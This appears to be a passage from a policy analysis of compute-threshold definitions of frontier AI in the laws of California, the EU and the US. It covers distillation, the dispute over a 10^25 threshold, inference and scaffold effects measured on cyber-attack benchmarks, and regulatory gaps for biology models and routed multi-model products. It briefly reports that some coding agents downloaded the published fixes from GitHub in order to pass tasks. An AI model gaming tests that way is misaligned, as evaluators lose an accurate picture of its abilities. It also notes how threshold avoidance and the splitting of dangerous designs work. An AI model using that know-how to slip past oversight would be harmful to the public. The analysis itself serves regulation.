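The fast column probably overstates what a small developer can do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. His invented example is mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each fragment of text. It might save about 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If much of the measured progress depends on scale in this way, a company can't use methods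 that worked at 10^26 FLOP in a run 216 times smaller and expect the same capability. The figures for the first year or so are more reliable because they involve runs closer in size to those at the frontier.

Even so, small models have caught up quickly. On the capability scale used by Ho and colleagues, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60, and GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model OpenAI released 16 months later, scores 1.66.

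Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A model needs much less training when it learns from a stronger model's answers, because it sees problems worked out in a consistent form, on whatever subjects its developer chooses. A model that learns from ordinary text has to work out for itself how to solve problems that the text may explain badly or not at all. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses its answers to train a small one with 2 × 10^25. The small model depends on all of that computation, but its own total under the American laws is 2 × 10^25. Each time the company improves the large model, it can train a better small one with the same amount of computation. Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5 in this way, although Anthropic has not confirmed it.

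The European total is somewhat broader. A recital of the AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, counts the generation of synthetic data, so the small model's total should include the computation that the large model uses to write its answers. The large model's original training is not part of that activity, so the small model's total is usually still too low to reflect the computation used to train the large model.

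The statistics may not separate the effects of distillation from those of better algorithms. A distilled model looks like any other model that performs well with little compute, so some of the sixfold gain may already be due to distillation. Adding a separate allowance for distillation to the table's figures could count the same savings twice.

### More models above the threshold

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to train a capable model, so some capable models can fall below a fixed compute threshold. Cheaper chips do not change the number of operations needed, but they let more companies exceed the threshold, because a start-up can now afford a training run that only a few companies could pay for before.

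CNAS projected that improvements in algorithms and hardware would together cut the cost of training a model to a given level of capability about 1,000-fold within five years, or about fourfold a year. A sixfold yearly gain from algorithms alone would cut the compute needed, and hence the cost at constant prices, nearly 8,000-fold in that time.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed the two main training compute thresholds by the end of 2028: between 103 and 306 above 10^25 FLOP, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI expected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The true number could be higher because Epoch's count leaves out many lesser-known or poorly documented models, especially once a threshold has fallen far behind the frontier. Epoch concluded that regulators would have to cope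 with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

Both forecasts came before Anthropic's disclosure and relied on public information about training runs. If outsiders overestimated other companies' runs too, the forecasts overstate how many models have passed 10^26. The upward trend is less doubtful, since computing is getting cheaper and companies are spending more on it.

The extra models are over-inclusive if a law uses "frontier" to mean the cutting edge, since a model three years behind the leaders does not belong in such a law. If the law aims to cover every model above some level of risk, the extra models belong on the list, which is even too short because better algorithms have put some equally capable models below the threshold. Raising the threshold would keep the law focused on the cutting edge, but it would leave out more of the models above that level of risk.

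Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest run so far and covers every model within a factor of ten of it. Their median forecast was that it would capture only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload stable, but it would not help capture capable models trained with less compute. If the largest run to date used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below it. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies have been reluctant to reveal.

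### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic had supported SB 53 and described its threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. In June 2026 it began recommending 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish argued that the lower threshold would cover capable models that 10^26 misses, and that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI speeds up research. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers. The company can't see its competitors' training data, but it believes its own methods are more efficient, which would put more of its models between the two thresholds.

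David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, opposed the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. In October, when a draft bill with this lower threshold was circulating in Congress, he said that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation, Sacks put leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and warned that compliance costs could favour well-funded laboratories over smaller ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

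Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened one part of this argument. The 10^27 figure may be right for some models, but it is a poor guide to where the frontier begins if several Claude models have advanced the frontier with less than 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 is within a factor of ten of the compute used to train those models, and closer for the ones well below 10^26.

Sacks's worry about smaller firms is stronger. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^25 operations cost $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can pay. The price will probably fall, which would bring more companies within the law's reach without any change to the law. Kumar and Manning forecast that about twice as many models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 as will exceed 10^26.

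How much a lower compute threshold would hurt small firms depends on what else is in the law. California reserves most duties for large developers, so lowering only its compute threshold would subject a start-up to just the lighter duties. Anthropic's proposal for large developers would work similarly if it set the bar for "large" high enough. If a law has no size condition, or one that growing companies soon meet, Sacks's prediction becomes much more plausible. He therefore objects mainly to which companies must comply, while McCandlish's argument is about which models they should have to assess.

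Each side also has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic may have more newly covered models than its competitors and still find compliance easier than a company with a fraction of its revenue, so its extra work does not refute Sacks's complaint that rich laboratories would gain an advantage. But exempting all models below 10^26 would also benefit any rich laboratory that trains efficiently, and Sacks accepts that the law could reasonably cover such companies.

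Lowering the threshold would also help only temporarily. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold, and as it became cheaper to reach, they would depend more on revenue tests or other conditions to protect small firms.

### Keeping the number current

Heim and Koessler expected regulators to update their compute thresholds, and thought the changes could go in either direction. Regulators might lower a threshold because algorithms have improved or attackers have become more numerous and skilful. They might raise it if evidence shows that covered models pose little risk, if a growing number of small developers exceed it, or if society becomes better at resisting attacks.

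The EU has the most direct procedure for changing its threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary through *delegated acts*, which are binding rules that a law empowers it to adopt. The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend the period by another three. The Commission can also add or change the benchmarks and indicators it uses.

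In the meantime, the Commission can use its power to designate individual models below 10^25. Caputo doubted that it could rely on this power for long. A regulator with limited staff can watch a handful of well-known companies and decide case by case on each new model, but it needs a simple cutoff once there are many developers. He therefore expected the 10^25 figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests.

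From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess each year whether the definitions of frontier models and developers still fit the technology, and to recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider whether developers can tell early and easily if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check the answer. These are largely the practical advantages that Heim and Koessler found in training compute, so these criteria somewhat favour keeping it. The governor's working group, however, had advised combining it with other measures.

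The department can recommend a new compute threshold but can't change it. If it recommended 10^25 in January 2027 and the legislature agreed that year, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a given capability would by then need only a sixth as much compute. New York and Illinois would each have to pass their own amendments to keep the three laws aligned.

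Which developers the law covers may soon matter much more in California. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for compulsory safety standards, independent testing during training and after release, and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. If these became law, failing to cover a capable model would be worse for the public, because its developer would not have to submit it to independent tests, and covering a harmless model would place a greater burden on its developer.

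Congress could give a federal agency the power to change a threshold, as Biden's order tried to do with the Department of Commerce. The statute would need to grant that power clearly, because federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. If Congress told an agency to regulate "frontier models" and left the term vague, a developer could challenge the agency's definition and a judge would decide what the term meant. The Supreme Court has also required clear permission from Congress before agencies decide questions of great economic and political importance. A change to the compute threshold would be easier to defend in court if the statute expressly allowed the agency to make it and specified the permitted reasons.

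Even then, the agency would usually have to publish a proposal, collect comments and respond to them before adopting the rule. If this took 18 months, the compute needed to reach a given capability could fall almost fifteenfold at the faster rate in the table.

American export controls faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when the government restricted sales of powerful computers according to their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It defined a supercomputer as a machine with at least 195 MTOPS in 1991 and raised the figure to 1,500 in 1994. Ordinary computers kept getting faster. In 1997 Congress required companies to notify the government before they exported machines above 2,000 MTOPS to about 50 countries, including China and Russia. The president could raise that limit only after informing Congress and waiting 180 days.

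In July 1999, President Clinton announced a higher limit for computer exports to certain countries. Before it took effect, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to exceed the old limit. By 2002 the government had raised the main licensing limit for those countries to 190,000 MTOPS, and in 2006 it replaced MTOPS with a different unit.

The export limits mostly became over-inclusive, because the same speed got cheaper every year. But no change in the limit could stop a buyer who could not get a supercomputer from connecting many ordinary computers, each below the limit, and running them as one.

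## How much capability do scaffolds and inference compute add?

A model can solve harder problems with the same weights if it has more time to work or a better scaffold. Neither adds to the training compute that the laws count. If the gains are small, regulators can treat capability as a property of the model, but if they are large, two systems built on the same model may need very different oversight.

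### One long attempt or many

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways to use inference compute. *Sequential* scaling lets the model work longer on a single attempt, so it can plan, check its work and correct mistakes. *Parallel* scaling runs several independent attempts at the same task and chooses among the answers. Some methods combine the two by exploring several lines of reasoning and continuing the promising ones.

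A long attempt helps most when a task has many steps and the model can detect when one has gone wrong. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 32 steps and the model has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If it can't correct mistakes, it completes the attack about 19% of the time (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). If it detects every failure and has enough budget to retry each failed step once, its chance of success rises to 99.75% per step and about 92% for the whole attack.

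With parallel attempts, if each has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If the chance of success on each attempt is *p* = 10%, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct answer. If *p* is zero, more attempts don't help. Someone also has to find the right answer among the ten. A hacker can run each program and keep the one that works, but a patient with ten different diagnoses has no such test. A majority vote helps only if the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

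This takes far less computation than training. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate that processing one *token*, or fragment of text, takes a minimum of about two operations per weight. Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Claude Opus 4 models have 450 billion weights in use. At that size, processing 50 million tokens would take about 4.5 × 10^19 operations, not counting the extra work that long inputs cause. Matching his estimate of the training compute would take about 1.5 million tasks of that size.

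Game-playing programs benefited from inference compute years before language models did. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, played far better when it searched through possible moves than when its network picked one without searching.

### The AI Security Institute's study

Much of the evidence on large token budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. In early 2026 it worked with the security company Irregular on hacking tests, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concluded that testers need large budgets to see what recent models can do.

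*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extends AISI's work beyond cybersecurity, reporting results for 12 models on seven benchmarks. The researchers ran six of the models on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. For the two cyber benchmarks, they reused earlier AISI results for ten models on one and five on the other, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

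The scaffold was a simple loop. Whenever the accumulated text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at each task. It was told whether each answer was correct in only five of those attempts. An attempt ended when the model used up its tokens, kept repeating the same answer, or was told that it had succeeded.

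| Benchmark | Work | Tasks | Token limit per attempt | Gain beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Jobs at a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million | 1.3 points above 7.3 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 100 | 30 million | 0.3 points above 16 million |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 10 million | 11.7 points above 1 million |
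| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 100 | 5 million | 11.9 points above 64,000 |
| HealthBench, hard set | Clinical questions | 100 | 10 million | 0.3 points above 16,000 |
| Narrow cyber tasks | Short hacking exercises | 71 | 50 million | All ten models still improving at the limit |
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a company network | 1 | 100 million | Three of five models still improving at the limit |

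The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary that adds further analyses, reports that results on these benchmarks improved by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench is a clearer exception, since all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens even though the limit was more than 600 times higher. A model can't test its medical advice the way it can test a program by running it.

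Feedback also made a difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model learned whether its answers were right and 8.3 points when it did not. Even 8.3 points is a generous estimate, because the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, and a real user might not know which one to trust. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 tasks, and the gain varied widely between models.

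In cybersecurity, a model gets feedback as it works, because an exploit either runs or fails. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, tested on a 32-step corporate attack and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Results improved by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in tokens, and going from 10 million to 100 million raised them by up to 59%.

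Defenders may gain less from extra inference compute than attackers do. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares hacking exercises with security investigations, which search computer records for signs of an attack. More inference compute helped some models with the hacking, but performance on the investigations did not improve in the same way and depended more on disciplined use of tools.

McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether a fixed budget is better spent on one attempt or ten. They divided each benchmark's maximum budget among ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, because a software task needs a long run before it produces anything useful. On HealthBench, longer single attempts had barely helped. Ten attempts raised the share of questions on which a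 model reached a set pass mark from 50% to 78%, but that gain requires someone who can recognise the best of the ten answers.

### Two hours or fourteen

A *time horizon* expresses a model's success rate as a length of human work. Testers first measure or estimate how long each task takes a skilled person. They then fit a curve to the model's results, which usually get worse as tasks get longer. In a simple version,

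chance of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for the task, β describes how sharply success falls on longer tasks, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for benchmark scores. At *t* = *h* the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR, a research organisation that popularised the measure, uses this level for software tasks. AISI uses 80% for its cyber tasks, which gives a shorter horizon for the same model. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task in human terms. The model itself may finish much faster.

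AISI estimated the frontier's 80% time horizon on cyber tasks, meaning the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The weights were the same in both cases, and attempts that needed more than 2.5 million tokens counted as failures under the smaller budget.

The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so the suite cannot show at what task length their success rate would begin to fall. METR has a similar difficulty outside cybersecurity. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also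 getting harder to measure.

A sevenfold rise in the horizon also does not mean that the model became seven times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour, difficulty kept rising with human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If cyber tasks behave similarly, the step from 2 to 14 hours is in the range where longer tasks are harder.

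Longer tasks also consume more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a person would need. Token use rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed between five and ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and can make a model appear incapable of tasks it could complete with more tokens.

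The effect is larger for newer models. Over the same increase in budget, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. That is a gain of a little over 3 hours, compared with 12 at the frontier, but the multiples are much closer, at sixfold and sevenfold. AISI's fitted trend for models released over the past year is better evidence, as it is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons at the lower budget double every 4.7 months (AISI's earlier estimate), those at the higher budget double about every 2.9 months. Over a year, horizons would grow about 6-fold at the lower budget and 17-fold at the higher.

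The improvement came mostly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its five attempts succeeded. Newer models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks in this comparison, and on five of the six they succeeded more reliably on the tasks within their reach. On four they also needed fewer tokens. The advantage of newer models lies mainly in making good use of a long attempt. They generally gained less than older models from dividing a budget among ten attempts, and on FrontierMath the three newest of the six models did at least as well with a single long attempt.

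### What a scaffold adds

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers, and further training on specially generated data. They compared these techniques by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques matched the gain from a more than fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched the gain from a more than twentyfold increase. Any further training usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original run. On a task where a technique gives a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 10^26.

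Those multiples apply to the models of the time. Developers have since trained some of the same abilities into the weights, such as step-by-step reasoning, which users once had to prompt for. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that reinforcement learning also lets one model both produce answers and judge them, where judging used to require a separate checker. A scaffold that supplies these abilities adds less to a current model than it did to a 2023 model.

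A modern scaffold, also called a *harness*, still provides tools, memory, checking and a way to divide work. Some tools can raise a score without making the model more skilful. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave coding agents access to the web, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from the code-sharing site GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

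How a scaffold manages memory matters because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding scaffold, summarises older material when the history gets too long. The much simpler mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool, keeps everything until the space runs out. With one Qwen model, running out of space ended 11 of 45 attempts at difficult repairs. The model also failed most of those tasks in the other scaffolds, so better memory would have led to few additional successes.

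METR's Triframe scaffold uses copies of a model to check possible actions before taking one. At each step, one copy gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action. Other scaffolds divide the work. In some, one copy writes a plan and another carries it out, while in others the main agent starts helpers to search through files.

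Minor details of a scaffold can also affect results. OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold, does not prompt a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. In the large set of software tasks that Liu and Han used, this ended 34 attempts by a Qwen model, 33 of which failed. Claude Code had 52 such replies and prompted the model to continue.

### Comparisons with the same model

To isolate a scaffold's effect, researchers have to run the same model on the same tasks in different scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's polished coding products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, and ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe.

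Neither commercial scaffold did significantly better. When METR resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's initial budget of 8 million tokens per task in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. METR acknowledged that its versions of the commercial scaffolds were still rough, and that its test agents worked alone, whereas both products normally have a human user who checks in. With no user present, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help.

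Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated many of the same combinations unchanged, a control that most comparisons lack. On 45 hard software repairs, a repeat run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could show that eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points.

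| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36–37 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23–24 | 20–21 | 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23–24 | 24–26 | 21–24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 19–22 | 18–20 | 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10–11 | 13–15 | 11 |

The table shows how many of the 45 hard repairs each of five models completed, with a range where repeat runs differed. Some scaffold choices still had a real effect. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored about 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent, but on the larger task set another Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two scaffolds. The choice of scaffold sometimes affected cost more than success. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in the most expensive scaffold as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain.

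The benchmark update *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) points the same way. It tested three models with public weights in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved around 96% of the tasks, which left little room for a scaffold to help. The choice of model explained little partly because the three models were similar.

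*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports the largest scaffold effect in a controlled experiment. GAIA is a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web research, files and several steps of reasoning. On its middle difficulty level, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of questions correctly in a plain loop and 84% in a scaffold with separate planning, acting and rating roles. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart.

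Starace calculated the 28-point gap after excluding attempts disrupted by a fault in one of Anthropic's web tools. Counting those attempts as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The plain loop also had a different web tool and no text editor. The experiment's third scaffold used the same tools as the planning, acting and rating design but divided the work differently, and across both levels it helped Opus about as much. The tools may therefore explain part of the apparent advantage of dividing the work. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode, so an explicit plan may have supplied reasoning they would normally do themselves.

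Collections of public results contain even bigger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a difference between a software scaffold and a general one, on a small set of software tasks, of 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and nearly 48 points for OpenAI's o4-mini. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Code did far better than the benchmark's own scaffold at reproducing scientific results, though part of the improvement came from correcting grading errors.

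A poor connection between scaffold and benchmark can inflate such gaps, and so can a small sample. In a study Liu and Han cite, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's success rate moved by 27 points between scaffolds, but the test had only 15 tasks, so the gap amounts to four tasks. Liu and Han calculate that even a test of 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

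The evidence on whether scaffolds matter less for better models is mixed. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, success on a software benchmark ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range covers two models, so it does not isolate the effect of the scaffold. Starace had predicted the same pattern and found it among the Claude models on GAIA's easier level, where the gap shrank from 25 points for the smallest model to 3 for the largest. On the harder level, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the pattern did not hold. Scaffolds may therefore still help strong models on harder tasks, even if they add little on easy ones.

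On software tasks, switching between competent scaffolds usually changes a current model's score by a few points. A missing tool, a poor connection, or a scaffold that does not suit the task can lower it by tens of points. None of these experiments measured how much a scaffold adds over having none, because every agent had one.

### Does the gain belong to the model or the system?

*Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, argues that people credit the model for results produced by the whole arrangement of scaffold and environment. AISI's figures support this. A model with a horizon of 2 hours on one budget and 14 hours on another has no single level of capability that a law could refer to. A developer that tests it on the smaller budget can report the result honestly and still underestimate what a customer with a larger budget will achieve.

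Someone who regards the model as the main source of risk can accept all of this and still argue that the benefit of extra compute depends on the model. On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, stopped improving well before the frontier did, apparently because the remaining steps were beyond it. The critique itself cites research in which changing the model inside a fixed scaffold doubled or tripled the success rate. If newer models also gain more from the same increase in budget, better models make inference compute more dangerous, and regulators are right to focus on models.

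The reply assumes that developers can find out how capable their models will be when given more inference compute. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, separates gains within the range of compute per task used in training from gains beyond it. Some recent models keep improving far past that range. Developers cannot have seen this performance during training, so a customer may be the first to see it unless somebody pays for very long tests before release.

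When a better model and a larger inference budget each make the other more useful, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them. Suppose an old model solves 10% of tasks on a small budget and 15% on a large one, while a new model solves 40% and 80%. Changing both the model and the budget adds 70 points. If the model changes first, it accounts for 30 of those points and the budget for 40. If the budget changes first, the model accounts for 65 and the budget for 5.

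A regulator needs to know only whether a model outside the law could, in a good enough system, do the things that make covered models dangerous. The two readings imply different answers, and existing results support one reading in some conditions and the other in others.

When models differ widely in capability and have similar resources, the better model scores higher in every scaffold. In Liu and Han's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 completed at least 36 of the 45 hard repairs in every scaffold, while no other model shown in the table exceeded 27. When models are close, the scaffold can change which one scores higher. On the harder GAIA tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 69% to Opus 4.7's 56% in the plain loop, but 75% to Opus 4.7's 84% in the scaffold with planning, acting and rating roles. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistent model rankings are across scaffolds,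 where 1 would be perfect agreement. The figure was 0.85 on CORE-Bench's hard set but 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, although the second estimate is very uncertain.

Unequal token budgets can reverse the ranking of models even in AISI's results. The model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours was well behind the frontier when both had the same budget, but with 50 million tokens its horizon was twice the frontier's with 2.5 million. If a four-hour horizon is enough for a particular attack, an attacker can use the older model with twenty times as many tokens instead of a frontier model.

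An experiment could distinguish between the readings by taking models from both sides of a legal threshold, giving each the best available scaffolds, and raising the inference budget until the results stopped improving. If no model below the threshold could do the dangerous tasks, the law could be based on models alone, provided that developers tested covered models with budgets as large as an attacker might use. If any of them could, the law would have to take systems into account as well or use a different threshold. AISI is working on one part of this experiment, which is how to find the smallest budget at which a model's capabilities stop growing.

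Few developers disclose how much training compute their models used, so nobody outside the companies can yet run the full experiment against the current thresholds. The AISI results rank models by release date, but Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed that newer models do not always use more training compute. Even if capability turned out to depend far more on the model than on the scaffold or the inference budget, training compute could still be the wrong way to identify the most capable models.

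## Which designs fall outside the legal wording?

A compute threshold applies only to AI that fits the rest of a law's definition. In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier model must first be a *foundation model*. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of California's law, defines this as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same definition word for word. A model that fails any part of it is not a frontier model, even if its training compute was far above the threshold.

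Neither law specifies how broad a data set must be or how many tasks count as a wide range. This matters little for a large language model trained on much of the internet. The wording is harder to apply to a model trained only on DNA, a product that contains several models, or a model whose training never quite ends.

### Narrow models in biology

A biological model can learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. It can then generate new sequences, which scientists use to design drugs and enzymes. The same capability might help someone design a toxin or a more dangerous virus.

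Such a model would probably fall outside California's law at any size. Genomes from thousands of species might count as a broad data set, but a model that produces only biological sequences is hard to describe as designed for generality of output. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help in making a biological weapon only if the help comes from a frontier model.

Biden's executive order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequences. By the usual approximation, training a model with 10 billion weights on 2 trillion fragments of sequence takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations (6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12), so the order covered such a model. The state laws would not cover it even without the word "foundation", because their threshold of 10^26 operations is more than 800 times higher.

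The biological threshold also had gaps. A model trained on 60% scientific papers and 40% DNA would have fallen under the 10^26 threshold instead, because its data were not primarily biological sequences. The higher threshold also applied to models trained on chemical structures, which might help with nerve agents. Yet the lower threshold of 10^23 operations covered a lot of harmless research. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a run of that size costs $100,000, which many university laboratories can afford. *Legal Considerations* makes the general point that the type of training data is harder to measure than its size but can capture information that numerical measures miss.

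The state laws have no such figure, and California's yearly review may not fill the gap. Under the law, the Department of Technology reconsiders the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "foundation model". The stated aim is a definition that fits foundation models at the frontier, so recommending the addition of specialised biological models would arguably go beyond the department's task.

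European law has a similar limit. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude some narrow models, including ones trained on 10^24 FLOP only to play chess or model the weather. The Commission accepts that a model with one kind of output, such as text or images, can be general if that output is flexible enough, but a developer could hardly argue that DNA is. The guidelines focus on language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, which leaves out biological models that aren't general-purpose. A general model fine-tuned for biology is more likely to be covered, since it can keep its generality.

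Recent biosecurity proposals rely less on model size and more on who can use a model and for what. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes software based on recommendations from NTI, a security organisation. It screens requests and designs, attaches a cryptographic signature to each design's record, and gives users more access if they have a verified legitimate purpose. It also checks whole sessions for users who split a dangerous design into harmless-looking pieces. In a test on 844 records, one of its screens caught 72% of those it should have flagged and wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest. That miss rate supports the view in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) that no single layer of protection is enough.

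That review also calls for system-level safeguards on biological agents, in which a language model operates databases, design software or laboratory equipment. These agents raise a further question under California law, which excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. If a frontier model helped an amateur run a specialised protein-design tool, the model's developer could argue that the tool did the dangerous work, and a regulator could answer that the amateur could not have used the tool alone.

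### Products with several models

Many products already use more than one model. Microsoft's *Boost processing performance by combining AI models* describes *expert routing*, in which software sends each request to the model best suited to its subject. A company might send technical questions to a model trained on its manuals and everything else to a general one, using several small models in place of a large one. The answer to any one question is no better than the chosen model's, but across many subjects the product can be better than any single model in it.

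The legal result depends on how the developer built the product. Suppose a company uses 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train eight networks together as parts of one mixture-of-experts model. That model is above the American threshold. If the company instead trains eight separate models with 2 × 10^25 operations each and puts a router in front of them, it uses the same total computation but has no frontier model. Joint training may well produce a better product, but the law would treat the two designs differently even if it didn't.

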